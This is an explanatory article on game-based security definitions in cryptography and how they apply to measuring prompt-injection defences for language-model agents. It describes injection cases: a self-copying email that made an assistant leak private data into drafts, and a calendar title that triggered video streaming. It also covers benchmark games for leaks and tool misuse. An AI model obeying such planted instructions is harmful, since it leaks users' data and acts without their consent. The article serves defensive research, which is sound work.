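# Game-based security definitions in cryptography and what they offer defences against prompt injection

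## Why cryptography defines security, and what prompt injection is

Cryptography is the study of techniques that protect information and computation against an attacker who tries to read, alter or forge messages. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked from precise definitions of what protection means. Many of these definitions take the form of a game, which specifies what the attacker may do and what counts as winning. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic resources wins noticeably more often than someone who guesses.

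Prompt injection is an attack on language models. The attacker places text in an email, web page or document that the model will read, and the model follows the instructions in that text as though its user had given them. Developers mostly measure their defences by trying a collection of attacks and counting how many succeed. In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed applying the cryptographers' method to prompt injection. Whether this works depends on how the method is built and how much of it is specific to ciphers.

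### Encryption, keys and message authentication

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that should be useless to anyone who intercepts it. In the classic setting, the sender and the receiver share a secret string, the key. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2007) describes such a scheme as three algorithms. The first generates a key, normally at random. The second takes the key and a plaintext and returns a ciphertext, and the third takes the key and a ciphertext and returns a plaintext. The scheme is correct if decrypting with the right key always returns the original plaintext. A correct scheme may still provide no secrecy, for example if encryption and decryption both return their input unchanged.

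In the late nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns its method. Cryptographers still assume that the attacker knows everything about a scheme except the key. Katz and Lindell give practical reasons for keeping only the key secret. Two people can hide a string of 100 bits more easily than a program thousands of times longer, and they can quickly replace it if it leaks. Attackers can reconstruct a secret algorithm from the software that contains it. A published algorithm also gets years of scrutiny from people who did not design it.

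A key can also protect a message that doesn't need to be secret. In message authentication, the sender uses the key to compute a short tag from the message and sends the tag with the message. The receiver, who holds the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key should be unable to produce a valid tag for a message of their own. Web browsers have long relied on one such method, HMAC.

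### Ciphers that held until someone broke them

For most of their history, the only standard for ciphers was surviving attack. Julius Caesar moved every letter three places along the alphabet, a method with no key. The shift cipher adds a key, the number of places to move, but there are only 26 keys and an attacker can try them all. Replacing each letter with another according to an arbitrary table gives about 2⁸⁸ possible keys, far too many to try, but such ciphers are still easy enough to break that newspapers print them as puzzles. The letter *e* makes up about 12.7% of ordinary English text, so the most common letter in a long ciphertext probably stands for *e*, and similar counts reveal the rest.

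The Vigenère cipher, invented in the sixteenth century, was designed to defeat letter counting. A short keyword, repeated along the message, sets the shift at each position, so the same plaintext letter can become different ciphertext letters. Many people thought the cipher unbreakable. Kasiski published a systematic attack in the mid-nineteenth century. A common word such as *the* will sometimes line up with the same part of the keyword and produce the same three ciphertext letters, and the distance between two such repeats is a multiple of the keyword's length. In Katz and Lindell's example, the repeats are 40 letters apart and the keyword has five letters. Once the attacker knows the length, they can treat the ciphertext as five interleaved shift ciphers and solve each one by counting letters.

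The cipher stood for some three hundred years, and throughout that time its reputation rested on the attacks people had happened to try. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, describes the whole field before 1982 as consisting of schemes and attacks, where the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it.

### From judgement to definition

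Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, took the first large step away from this. Whitfield Diffie (2015) recounts that Shannon wrote a confidential report on the mathematics of cryptography in 1945, which led to both his founding paper on information theory and *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Shannon defined perfect secrecy to mean that the ciphertext gives an eavesdropper no information about the message, however much computing power the eavesdropper has. Some ciphers meet this standard, but they need a key as long as the message, and the parties can use each key only once.

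Most applications cannot meet that requirement, so cryptographers needed a weaker definition, which was harder to write than it looks. Katz and Lindell report that their students usually first suggest that a scheme is secure if no attacker can find the key, but a scheme that ignores its key and outputs the plaintext meets that definition. The students then suggest that no attacker should be able to recover the plaintext. A scheme that reveals 90% of every message still meets this definition, and if the message is an employment contract made up of standard clauses, the salary may well be in that 90%.

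Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali closed these gaps. The public-key systems of the time used trapdoor functions, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, compared this to covering one's face with a handkerchief, which doesn't stop close friends from recognising the wearer or strangers from seeing the wearer's height and hair colour. Similarly, a function that is hard to reverse on random numbers might be easy to reverse on English sentences, and even where it is hard to reverse, it may reveal part of the message. Two people playing cards over the telephone would have to abandon the game if the encryption leaked even the colour of a card.

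Their definition excludes all such leaks at once. In the journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) required that anything an attacker can efficiently compute about the message from the ciphertext, the attacker could also efficiently compute without it. The 1982 paper had already quantified the idea. If a yes-or-no property holds for a share p of all messages (with p at least one half), an attacker who always answers "yes" is right with probability p. An attacker who beats p by more than ε has an ε advantage. A scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way cannot meet the definition, so their scheme uses random coin tosses, which give each bit of a message many possible encryptions.

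They also proved that the scheme meets the definition as long as one problem in number theory is hard. The problem is to tell whether a number is a perfect square in arithmetic modulo the product of two unknown primes, and anyone who could break the scheme could also solve it. Nobody has proved the problem hard, but it is public, and mathematicians had been working on it for generations, including Gauss, who discussed it in 1801. Cryptographers call this kind of proof a reduction, and they call the unproved claim it relies on a hardness assumption.

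Rogaway describes what followed as the birth of a science, and estimated in 2004 that about half the papers at the leading cryptography conferences worked in this style. He admits that his history is simplified and that others were reaching similar ideas at the same time. He also claims that a definition can be worth having even when nobody can prove a theorem about it, because it lets people agree on what they are arguing about. This claim bears directly on AI.

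### Instructions hidden in data

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by choosing a token using these probabilities, adding it to the sequence, and repeating. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a browser or a bank account, so that some of its output causes actions.

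Conventional software keeps its instructions separate from the data it works on. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model has no such boundary, because the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an incoming email all arrive as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens. Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation.

In one reported case, researchers attacked an email assistant by sending its user an email containing a passage that used role-play to make the model obey it. The passage instructed the model to copy the passage itself into its output, along with private data. When the user later asked the assistant to draft new messages, it read the old email and wrote drafts that contained both the private data and the hidden instructions. The user sent them, which leaked the private data to other people and put the same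 instructions in their mailboxes, where their assistants could read them.

Message authentication would not have helped here. A tag can establish that an email came from its stated sender and that nobody altered it on the way. The attacker could have written under their own name, with every tag valid, because the attack depended on what the model did with a genuine email.

The harm grows with what the model can do. A chatbot that obeys a planted sentence may give a bad summary. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that once a model holds credentials, planted text can lead it to disclose data or make unauthorised changes. In another demonstration that Schneier and colleagues describe, attackers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, and a user who had asked only about upcoming meetings ended up streaming live video of themselves over Zoom.

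### Learned defences, isolation and the attack success rate

Defences fall broadly into two families. A learned defence relies on a trained model to resist the attack. A developer may train the assistant's own model on examples of injected emails until it ignores instructions that arrive inside data, or put a second model in front of it to detect suspicious text. Isolation uses ordinary code to limit what untrusted text can cause, whatever the model outputs. For example, the program around the email assistant might block messages to any address the user has not typed.

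Isolation stops only the attacks its rule covers. The address rule would stop an assistant from sending the mailbox to a stranger, but it would not have stopped the self-copying email, because the user sent those drafts to people the user had chosen. Stopping that attack requires a rule about which text may flow into which draft, and a strict rule also blocks things the user wants. Schneier and colleagues nevertheless recommend this direction. They hold that developers cannot fix prompt injection in current language models, and should assume that planted text will get in and restrict what it can lead to. Their argument from the single token sequence explains why the attack is possible, but not how rare training can make it.

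The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks, drawn from published collections, that reach their goal. *AgentDojo*, a test environment from 2024, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases across email, banking, travel and office work, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Another collection, *InjecAgent*, has 1,054 cases. If six of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded, the rate would be about 1%.

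An attack success rate can be low for reasons other than a good defence. A system that refuses half of its legitimate requests will also refuse many attacks, which is why *AgentDojo* measures usefulness alongside security. The model may also be too incompetent to do what the attacker wants. In *WASP*, a test of agents that operate web browsers, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. *WASP* attributes much of the agents' remaining safety to incompetence, and that safety shrinks as models improve. The rate also depends on who wrote the attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to its responses, may succeed where a fixed list of attacks fails. Kerckhoffs would have assumed an attacker who knows the defence.

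### One per cent and 2⁻¹⁰⁰

Suppose a vendor reports that 1% of attacks on its assistant succeed, and the designers of a cipher claim that no attacker with a stated amount of computing time has an advantage above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10³⁰. (Both figures are illustrations. Rogaway's example of a small advantage is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.) The difference in size alone matters in practice, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who sent a hundred emails would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

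Even if the vendor reduced its figure to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as well, the two claims would still mean different things. The vendor's figure is an average over attacks that somebody wrote and ran, while the cipher's is an upper bound for every attacker within the stated budget, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet. The Vigenère cipher would have had a very low attack success rate in 1700, before a general method for breaking it was known.

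The ceiling on an attacker's success usually holds only under a hardness assumption, and the evidence for that assumption is still that capable people have tried to solve the problem and failed. But cryptographers can concentrate those attempts on a few precisely stated problems, so that failure to solve one of them supports every scheme built on it. By contrast, a vendor's test attacks usually concern one model in one configuration. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that security claims should state the model version, the permissions, the computing budget and the exact boundary between trusted and untrusted parts, because a change in any of these can change the result.

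### Proposals to use the method for AI

Villa, Durak, Kohno and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit case for bringing the whole approach to AI security in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They compare AI security today to cryptography before 1982, when a design counted as secure until someone found an attack. They argue that without a common definition, it is difficult to compare the protection that different systems give. *Progent* and *Conseca*, for example, both restrict agents with policies, but *Progent* lets the user's requests update the policy, while *Conseca* divides the work between two agents. Villa and colleagues therefore propose one game for correct behaviour when nobody is attacking and another for behaviour under attack.

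Other papers use the same methods. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses three security games to measure prompt injection, leaks of private records and misuse of tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) offers mechanised (computer-checkable) definitions for agents.

Villa and colleagues themselves stress the difficulty of deciding whether the attacker has won. A game needs a rule for this that is simple enough for a program to apply. Such a rule is easy to write for encryption, since the attacker either guesses the hidden property or does not. They concede that no algorithm can decide in general whether an assistant's answer was correct, useful or harmful. *AgentSecBench* gets round this in its prompt-injection game by planting a request for a random string and counting a win when the string appears in the model's output, which a program can check instantly. But an assistant that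 leaked a salary and never printed the string would count as safe in that game.

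## The cryptographic security game and the attacker's advantage

A security game has two players. The attacker is any program that tries to break the scheme. The challenger is a program that runs the scheme honestly, keeps its secrets and answers the questions the rules permit. The game is a probability experiment, and Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, an introduction to electronic voting, warn readers against treating it as a procedure that somebody carries out. The challenger draws keys and flips coins at random, and the definition concerns how often the attacker would win over all those random choices. The definition applies even if nobody plays the game, though people sometimes do.

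### The indistinguishability game

The standard game for secrecy is called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. For a scheme with a shared key, it runs as follows.

1. The challenger generates a random key and keeps it.
2. The attacker sends messages of its choice, and the challenger returns the encryption of each one.
3. The attacker sends two different messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
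4. The challenger flips a fair coin to get a secret bit b, which is 0 or 1. It encrypts m₀ if b is 0 and m₁ if b is 1, and returns the ciphertext.
5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, including encryptions of m₀ and m₁.
6. The attacker outputs a guess for b and wins if the guess is right.

In steps 2 and 5 the challenger acts as an encryption oracle, so the attacker sees its inputs and outputs but never the key. This access is realistic because attackers can often influence what other people encrypt. For example, anyone can email a company that keeps an encrypted archive of its mail. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, gives a version for public-key encryption that needs no such queries, because the attacker receives the public key and can encrypt for itself.

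The attacker guesses only one bit, but it picks the two messages, so it can choose a pair that exposes whatever the scheme leaks. If the scheme reveals any digit of the salary in an employment contract, the attacker submits two contracts that differ only in that digit. If a message is a list of "buy" and "sell" orders for a stockbroker, and the scheme reveals only how many are "buy", the attacker submits one list with all buys and one with all sells. A scheme that passes this test also resists key recovery, even though key recovery isn't part of the rules, because an attacker who found the key could decrypt the ciphertext from step 4. Shoup notes that this definition is equivalent to semantic security, Goldwasser and Micali's original requirement.

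### Advantage

An attacker who ignores the ciphertext and flips a coin wins half the time, so the baseline is one half. The advantage measures how far the attacker gets above it:

advantage = 2 × (probability of winning − ½)

The factor of two scales the advantage so that it is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for an attacker who always wins. An attacker who wins 75% of the time has advantage 0.5.

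The same number comes from comparing the attacker's outputs for the two values of the secret bit. Suppose the attacker outputs 1 in 80% of the runs where the challenger encrypted m₁, and in 30% of the runs where it encrypted m₀. The attacker is right in 80% of the first group and 70% of the second, or 75% overall. Its advantage is the difference between the two rates at which it outputs 1, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. In general, if those rates are p₁ and p₀, the attacker wins with probability ½p₁ + ½(1 − p₀) = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀), and its advantage is p₁ − p₀. An attacker whose output doesn't depend on which message the challenger encrypted has no advantage, however much computation it does.

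Some papers leave out the factor of two. Shoup defines the advantage as the absolute difference between the probability of winning and one half, which gives the attacker described above an advantage of 0.25 instead of 0.5. He takes the absolute value because an attacker who is wrong 90% of the time can be right 90% of the time by reversing its answers. The choice of convention doesn't affect whether an advantage is tiny, but it matters when comparing exact figures, since an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰ with the factor of two is 2⁻⁴¹ without it.

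### Why deterministic encryption loses

A deterministic scheme always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext under a given key. To beat it, the attacker chooses two different messages of equal length, X and Y. In step 2 it asks for the encryption of X and stores the result. In step 3 it submits X as m₀ and Y as m₁. It guesses 0 if the new ciphertext matches the stored one and 1 if it doesn't.

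This attacker always wins. If the challenger encrypted X, the ciphertexts match because the scheme is deterministic. If it encrypted Y, they must differ, since otherwise the receiver could not tell whether to decrypt to X or Y. The attacker's advantage is therefore 2 × (1 − ½) = 1, after a single query and almost no computation. A stronger cipher would not help, because the attack does not depend on the key or the cipher's inner workings.

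This can also cause harm in practice. For example, a command post might regularly send one of two orders, "fire" or "hold". An eavesdropper who sees a missile launch after one ciphertext can recognise that order whenever the post sends it again.

Some deterministic schemes fail even if the attacker makes no queries. Many ciphers work on blocks of fixed size, and the simplest way to encrypt a longer message is to encrypt each block separately. The attacker submits one message made of two identical blocks and one made of two different blocks. It can then tell which message was encrypted by checking whether the two halves of the ciphertext are the same.

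Randomised encryption removes these attacks. For each message, the encryption algorithm draws a fresh random string R and uses the key and R to compute a pad as long as the message. It combines the pad with the message using XOR, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. The sender transmits R along with the result. The receiver uses the key and R to recompute the pad, then applies XOR with it again, which restores the message.

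Now two encryptions of X look unrelated, and the attacker's comparison fails unless the challenger draws an R it has used before. If R has 128 bits and the attacker has made about a billion queries (2³⁰), the chance of this is at most about 2⁻⁹⁸. The attacker wins in that case and otherwise has to guess, so its advantage is also at most about 2⁻⁹⁸. This calculation covers only one attack. Showing that no other attacker does better requires a proof, which depends on an assumption about the function that produces the pads.

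Changing R each time is not always enough. In another common method, cipher block chaining, the sender XORs the first block of the message with a starting value before encrypting it. Suppose the starting value is a counter, 0 for the first message and 1 for the second. The attacker asks for the encryption of the message 0 and receives the encryption of 0 XOR 0, which is 0. It then submits the messages 0 and 1, knowing that the next starting value will be 1. If the challenger picks the message 1, it encrypts 1 XOR 1, which is also 0, so the earlier ciphertext block appears again. If it picks the message 0, a different block appears. The attacker's advantage is 1, although no starting value repeated. Cipher block chaining therefore needs starting values that the attacker cannot predict.

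### The forgery game

Hiding a message doesn't stop anyone from changing it. In *Message Authentication*, a chapter of their lecture notes, Bellare and Rogaway give the example of a customer who encrypts an instruction to transfer $100 with a one-time pad, which XORs the message with a random key of the same length and meets Shannon's standard of perfect secrecy. An attacker who knows where the "1" sits in the message can XOR that part of the ciphertext with the difference between the codes for "1" and "9". The bank then decrypts an instruction to transfer $900. The attacker can do this without knowing the key or breaking the pad's secrecy, so Bellare and Rogaway conclude that integrity needs its own definition.

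In their game for message authentication, the challenger also starts by drawing a random key. The attacker may send any message and receive its tag. It may also submit any message together with a tag, and the challenger tells it whether the receiver would accept the pair. The attacker wins if it ever submits a forgery, which is an accepted pair whose message it had not already requested a tag for.

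This game has no secret bit, so the attacker's advantage is the probability of winning. An attacker with no insight can still guess tags. A million guesses succeed with a probability of at most about one in 4,000 if tags are 32 bits long, and about 2⁻¹⁰⁸ if they are 128 bits long. The baseline is therefore close to zero, and the defender can lower it by making tags longer.

Two failed schemes show how the game works. The first splits a message into blocks, applies a keyed function F to each block, and XORs the results to make the tag. If a message consists of the same block twice, the two results cancel and the tag is all zeros, so the attacker can forge a tag for that message without requesting any tags.

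The designer could stop that attack by attaching each block's position number to the block before applying F. But the attacker can then choose two possible first blocks, A₁ and B₁, and two possible second blocks, A₂ and B₂. It asks for the tags of A₁A₂, A₁B₂ and B₁A₂ and XORs them together. The contributions of A₁ and A₂ each occur twice and cancel, which leaves the correct tag for B₁B₂, a message the attacker never submitted. Both attacks work no matter how strong F is.

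The second attack depends on the attacker being able to choose which messages receive tags. Bellare and Rogaway concede that this can look unrealistic, but answer that a service that forwards its customers' messages under its own tag gives every customer this ability. They also prefer to overestimate attackers, since a scheme that survives a stronger attacker also survives a weaker one. For a similar reason, the game counts a forgery of gibberish as a win, because the designer of a tag can't know which strings a future receiver will act on.

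### Prompt injection as a forbidden event

Keeler and Smyth distinguish indistinguishability games from reachability games, in which the attacker tries to put a system into a state it should never reach. An election needs both kinds of game. They define ballot secrecy by whether an attacker can tell two arrangements of votes apart, and verifiability partly by whether an attacker can produce a false result that passes the official check.

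Forgery is a reachability game, and prompt injection looks much more like forgery than like guessing a bit. An attacker who emails an assistant wins when the assistant pays a bogus invoice or deletes files its user wanted to keep. Like a forger, this attacker must send something that the receiver will act on. The baseline is also similar, since an assistant that nobody is attacking should almost never pay a stranger. If the planted random string that counts as a win in *AgentSecBench* is long enough, it too would almost never appear by accident.

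Language models make mistakes without any attacker, however, so the baseline for an agent may be above zero. In a hypothetical example, an assistant sends a payment to the wrong account in 0.2% of ordinary runs and 1.2% of runs under attack. The attack accounts for only the extra percentage point. Shoup's definition already allows for such a baseline, because the target probability can be 0, one half, or the probability of some event in a different game, where the same attacker faces a different challenger.

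Still, some injections mainly aim to steal secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* defines a leak by whether the attacker can tell two values of the user's private data apart. This is closer to the guessing game and suits an attack that steals a password. The definition excludes injections that make an agent act without leaking anything, such as one that deletes a file. A forbidden-event game can cover both kinds of harm, but only if someone first specifies which events are forbidden.

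The resemblance to forgery is also limited. The receiver of a tagged message tests it with a key that the attacker lacks, but a language model applies no comparable test to a sentence in an email before deciding whether to follow it.

### Trivial wins

A security definition is useless if its rules let the attacker win in ways that no useful scheme could prevent, because every scheme then counts as insecure. Cryptographers call these "trivial wins" and write rules to exclude them. In the forgery game, an attacker who has seen a valid message and tag could send the same pair again, and the receiver would accept it because the recomputed tag would match. The rules therefore count a forgery only if the message is new.

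A trivial win in the game can still do damage outside it. A thief who resends the genuine instruction "transfer $1,000 to me" receives another $1,000 each time. Bellare and Rogaway exclude these replays from the basic definition because the receiver can stop them separately by keeping a record between messages.

The secrecy game similarly requires m₀ and m₁ to have equal length. Ordinary encryption does not hide a message's length, so an attacker who could submit one short message and one long one could tell which had been encrypted from the size of the ciphertext. This rule also excludes a real leak, since someone who sees that a hospital has sent a patient four encrypted pages instead of the usual four lines has learned something. The lecture notes for *CS 346*, a university course in cryptography, place the restriction on the attacker instead. An attacker who tries to create a valid ciphertext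 is "admissible" only if its final output is not one of the ciphertexts the challenger gave it.

The same problem comes up with agents. In one example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Alice tells her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the instruction "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. The paper does not count this as a leak, because the attacker could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting. It does count as a leak if an injected instruction extracts a password reset code that the agent also holds, since no meeting request would have produced the code. Counting every obeyed instruction as a win for the attacker would have treated the two cases alike.

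A definition also has to rule out trivial defences. If an encryption algorithm turns every message into a row of zeros, the attacker can do no better than guess, and a receiver that rejects every tag never accepts a forgery. A separate correctness requirement excludes both. For message authentication, it means that the receiver must accept genuine tags. For agents, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* points out that a monitor that blocks every tool call satisfies the paper's definition of security, so developers must check separately that the agent can finish its tasks.

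### Every attacker, including those nobody has written

A scheme satisfies the definition if every attacker within a stated budget of time and queries has only a tiny advantage. The budget is necessary because an attacker with unlimited time could usually try every key. The rules fix what the attacker may see and do, but within the budget it may use any method to arrive at its guess.

It doesn't matter who writes the attacker. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gives a language model the source code of a cryptographic algorithm and a way to play security games against it. The model has to name a game it can win and write a program that wins it. The evaluators then run the program and check whether it wins a large enough fraction of games. If it does, the algorithm fails that particular security definition, just as it would if a mathematician had written the program. If the model finds no winning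 attack, that is only weak evidence that the algorithm is secure.

Passing a test of known attacks is also weak evidence of security. The tag scheme with numbered blocks would have scored perfectly on a test of repeated-block attacks, but it still did not meet the security definition.

### What the game leaves out

In a security definition, "every attacker" means every attacker who follows the rules of the game, and those rules give the attacker only the challenger's answers. The time a real computer takes and the power it draws can depend on the key. Cryptographers call these side channels, and a proof about the game covers them only if the game includes them.

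*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which Alice approves the exact text of an agent's reply, and a monitor lets the agent send that text once. An email from the attacker tells the agent to send a private value instead. If the private value differs from the approved reply, the monitor blocks it and the agent later sends the reply as planned. If the two are identical, the monitor lets the injected message through and blocks the planned one. Either way the attacker receives one message with the same contents, but in the second case it arrives a step earlier, so an attacker who sees when messages arrive learns whether the private value equals the reply. The paper proves the agent secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, and insecure against one who also sees their timing.

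The game doesn't model stolen keys either. The challenger generates the key and keeps it secret, but a real administrator might store it on a laptop and lose the laptop. Whoever finds the laptop could then read everything encrypted with that key, even though the theorems about the scheme would still be true.

Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, call cryptography highly brittle, because a single programming error can make the most secure system completely insecure, and no amount of unit testing will reveal it. For the randomised scheme above, a programmer's test would probably check that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original. A faulty program that used the same R every time would pass this test, but its encryption would be deterministic, so an attacker could win the game with advantage 1.

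Even when source code is correct, the compiler that translates it into machine instructions could introduce a weakness. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) proves, with a proof assistant that checks each step, that compilation preserves the security of an implementation of ML-KEM, a standard method for establishing a shared key. It also extends the result to game-based security properties in general. This closes one gap between the security definition and the running system. Keeler and Smyth use "election scheme" for the cryptographic protocol and "voting system" for its implementation, and they warn that a secure scheme doesn't guarantee a secure system.

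When a game omits a power that turns out to matter, cryptographers can often write a stronger game that gives it to the attacker. For example, a server that responds differently to valid and invalid ciphertexts leaks information about what they decrypt to, so stronger secrecy games let the attacker request decryptions as well as encryptions.

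## Security games written for language models and agents

A security game for a language model must define what the attacker can see and change, what counts as a win, and which baseline to subtract from the attacker's success rate. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Durak, Kohno, Maharramli and Roesner try to define these for every kind of AI system. They call any system that learns from data and then answers queries an AIOracle. This includes chatbots and classifiers, and also agents, since an agent is a model whose answer is a program that a computer then runs.

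### The AIOracle game

An AIOracle has a learning phase and an inference phase. The learning phase can have several rounds, which correspond to stages of real training such as pre-training on web pages and fine-tuning on labelled examples. In each round, one algorithm collects training data from everything available in the world, and another updates the model with it. In the inference phase, the model receives a prompt and a context and returns a result. The prompt is the user's request, and the context is whatever the system adds, such as the developer's rules, retrieved documents and tool output. An email with a planted instruction is therefore part of the context.

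Villa and colleagues use a predicate, φ, to determine whether a result is acceptable. It takes the prompt, the context and the result, and returns true if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and false otherwise. If a user asks "what is my next meeting?" and the assistant answers that it is the one after the current meeting, the answer is correct but useless, so φ returns false. φ also depends on who runs the system. If a developer wanted a model to tell people that elephants can fly, φ would accept that answer.

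The completeness game measures how well the system works. The challenger trains the model through all its rounds. An algorithm B, which has not seen the model, then produces a prompt and a context, and the model returns a result. The system is p-complete if, for every efficient B, φ accepts the result with probability at least p.

The security game adds an attacker, whose powers depend on a set of flags. The flags can let the attacker:

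- see the model after a given round of training
- replace the training data in a given round
- query the finished model as an oracle
- supply the context at inference

The attacker also chooses the prompt, and it wins if φ rejects the result. Another predicate excludes trivial wins. For example, an attacker that has trained the model to say that elephants can fly does not win by then asking whether they can.

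The attacker's advantage is its probability of winning minus (1 − p). If an assistant is 0.98-complete and an attacker makes it produce an unacceptable result 5% of the time, the advantage is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. The system is secure with bound ε if every efficient attacker with the stated flags has an advantage of at most ε. One game covers stolen data, corrupted answers and a system that stops working, because φ can reject all three. Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem about building a secure system from one model that proposes results and another that checks them.

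### When an injection counts as an ordinary error

Although the completeness game is meant to describe the system when nobody is attacking it, B can be any efficient algorithm and can choose any context, including an email with a planted instruction. The value of p therefore already includes the damage from the best attack by someone who can neither see nor query the model. Villa and colleagues note that completeness matches the security game for an attacker who can only supply the context.

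This attacker therefore never has a positive advantage. Suppose the most effective email an outsider could write makes an assistant misbehave 30% of the time. Then p is at most 0.7, and the baseline is at least 0.3. The assistant satisfies the security definition with ε = 0 against that outsider, and only the low value of p shows a problem. Anyone who uses the definition for prompt injection has to either report p as well as ε or measure the baseline on prompts and contexts from the system's ordinary work, instead of letting B choose them.

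The attacker's control of the prompt is also a poor match for most prompt injection. The sender of a malicious email, for example, does not choose what the recipient asks the assistant to do with it.

### Noninterference and the three AgentSecBench games

Alpay and Alpay's *AgentSecBench* assumes an honest user and an attacker who controls only the untrusted text. Its security definition adapts noninterference, a property from older work on computer security. A program has this property if changing an input it should ignore doesn't change what an observer sees.

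An agent can't ignore its user's emails entirely, because the user may want a summary of them. The definition therefore includes a leakage function, which specifies what the agent may legitimately take from the untrusted text. It then compares two runs with the same rules and the same user request. In one, the attacker writes the untrusted text. In the other, the text is harmless but has the same permitted content. The agent satisfies the definition with bound ε if, for every efficient attacker,

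|P(violation with the attacker's text) − P(violation with the harmless text)| ≤ ε

Three games apply this. In the instruction game, the user asks for a one-sentence summary of a document whose footer contains an instruction to output a marker string made up for the test. In the confidentiality game, the model receives records from two customers of the same service. The user asks about one customer, and a planted comment contains a request for the passphrase in the other's record. In the tool game, the user's policy allows only a tool that creates support tickets, and an untrusted tool result contains an instruction to send an external email.

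Each attack has a harmless counterpart with the same request and the same permitted content. The empirical advantage is the share of attack runs that produce a violation minus the share of harmless runs that do. If five of eight attack runs and one of eight harmless runs produced a violation, the advantage would be 0.5. Subtracting the harmless share keeps violations that the system often commits without an attack from inflating the attacker's score.

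### Results by type of defence

Alpay and Alpay tested six setups on two small open models, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. They ran eight attacks and eight harmless twins per game on each model, for 576 runs in total. No harmless run produced a violation, so the advantage always equals the attack success rate.

Two of the defences work on any text. Delimiters put boundary markers around the untrusted text and add a statement that it is data. A pattern filter replaces lines that look like commands. The other two use a policy. Customer filtering removes records that belong to other customers, and a tool allowlist removes the names of forbidden tools from what the model reads. The last setup combines all four. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 16, counting both models together.

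| Defence | Planted instruction | Other customer's secret | Forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Delimiters | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Pattern filter | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Customer filtering | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Tool allowlist | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All combined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Customer filtering and the allowlist each stopped every attack in the game it was built for but did not help in the others. Delimiters helped somewhat in the tool game but coincided with three times as many leaks in the confidentiality game. Sixteen runs are too few for a difference of one or two to mean much.

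We can learn nothing about the defences from the instruction game, because the undefended models never output the marker either. The models were also not very capable. Even without a defence, their answers to harmless requests contained only about 36% of the terms that Alpay and Alpay expected.

The combined defence got a perfect score because one of its steps deletes strings that look like the planted secrets, and a model can't repeat a random string that it never read. Deletion would be less reliable for a secret with no recognisable format, such as the fact that a customer is about to go bankrupt. Alpay and Alpay record separately whether the marker was still visible to the model, so a reader can distinguish a model that resisted an instruction from one that never saw it.

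The noninterference definition covers every efficient attacker, but the experiment used one fixed style of attack in each game, with no adaptive attackers or disguised instructions. Apart from sampling error, the measured advantage is therefore only a lower bound on the best attacker's advantage.

### Guessing a secret from harmless text

The guessing game for ciphers is easier to adapt to language models than the other games, because the challenger knows the secret and can check the guess. *Automating Prompt Leakage Attacks on Large Language Models Using Agentic Approach* (Sternak, Runje and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define secrecy for a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. The challenger runs the model with either the original prompt or a sanitised copy that omits the secrets. The attacker knows both prompts, questions the model and guesses which one is in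 use. As with ciphers, the attacker's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "original" when the original is in use and how often it does so when the sanitised copy is in use.

If the sanitised copy were empty, the model would behave so differently that any attacker could tell which copy was in use, even if no secret had leaked. Sternak and colleagues recommend replacing each secret with a plausible fake, which serves the same purpose as requiring m₀ and m₁ to have equal length. The game still can't protect an instruction whose purpose is to change the answers. If the prompt forbids the model to discuss competitors, a customer can find that out by asking about them.

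Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, ran a guessing test on seven large models. They gave each model one of 15 secret words and asked it to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at the word. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to choose the one that matched a given word. Five models made 420 choices each, and the other two made slightly fewer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

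Although none of the stories contained the secret word, Llama 4 matched words to stories correctly 79% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 78%, DeepSeek V3.2 78%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71% and Grok 4 64%. Llama 4's advantage was about 0.59. In one story whose secret was "violin", the model described a slender stringed instrument with amber wood.

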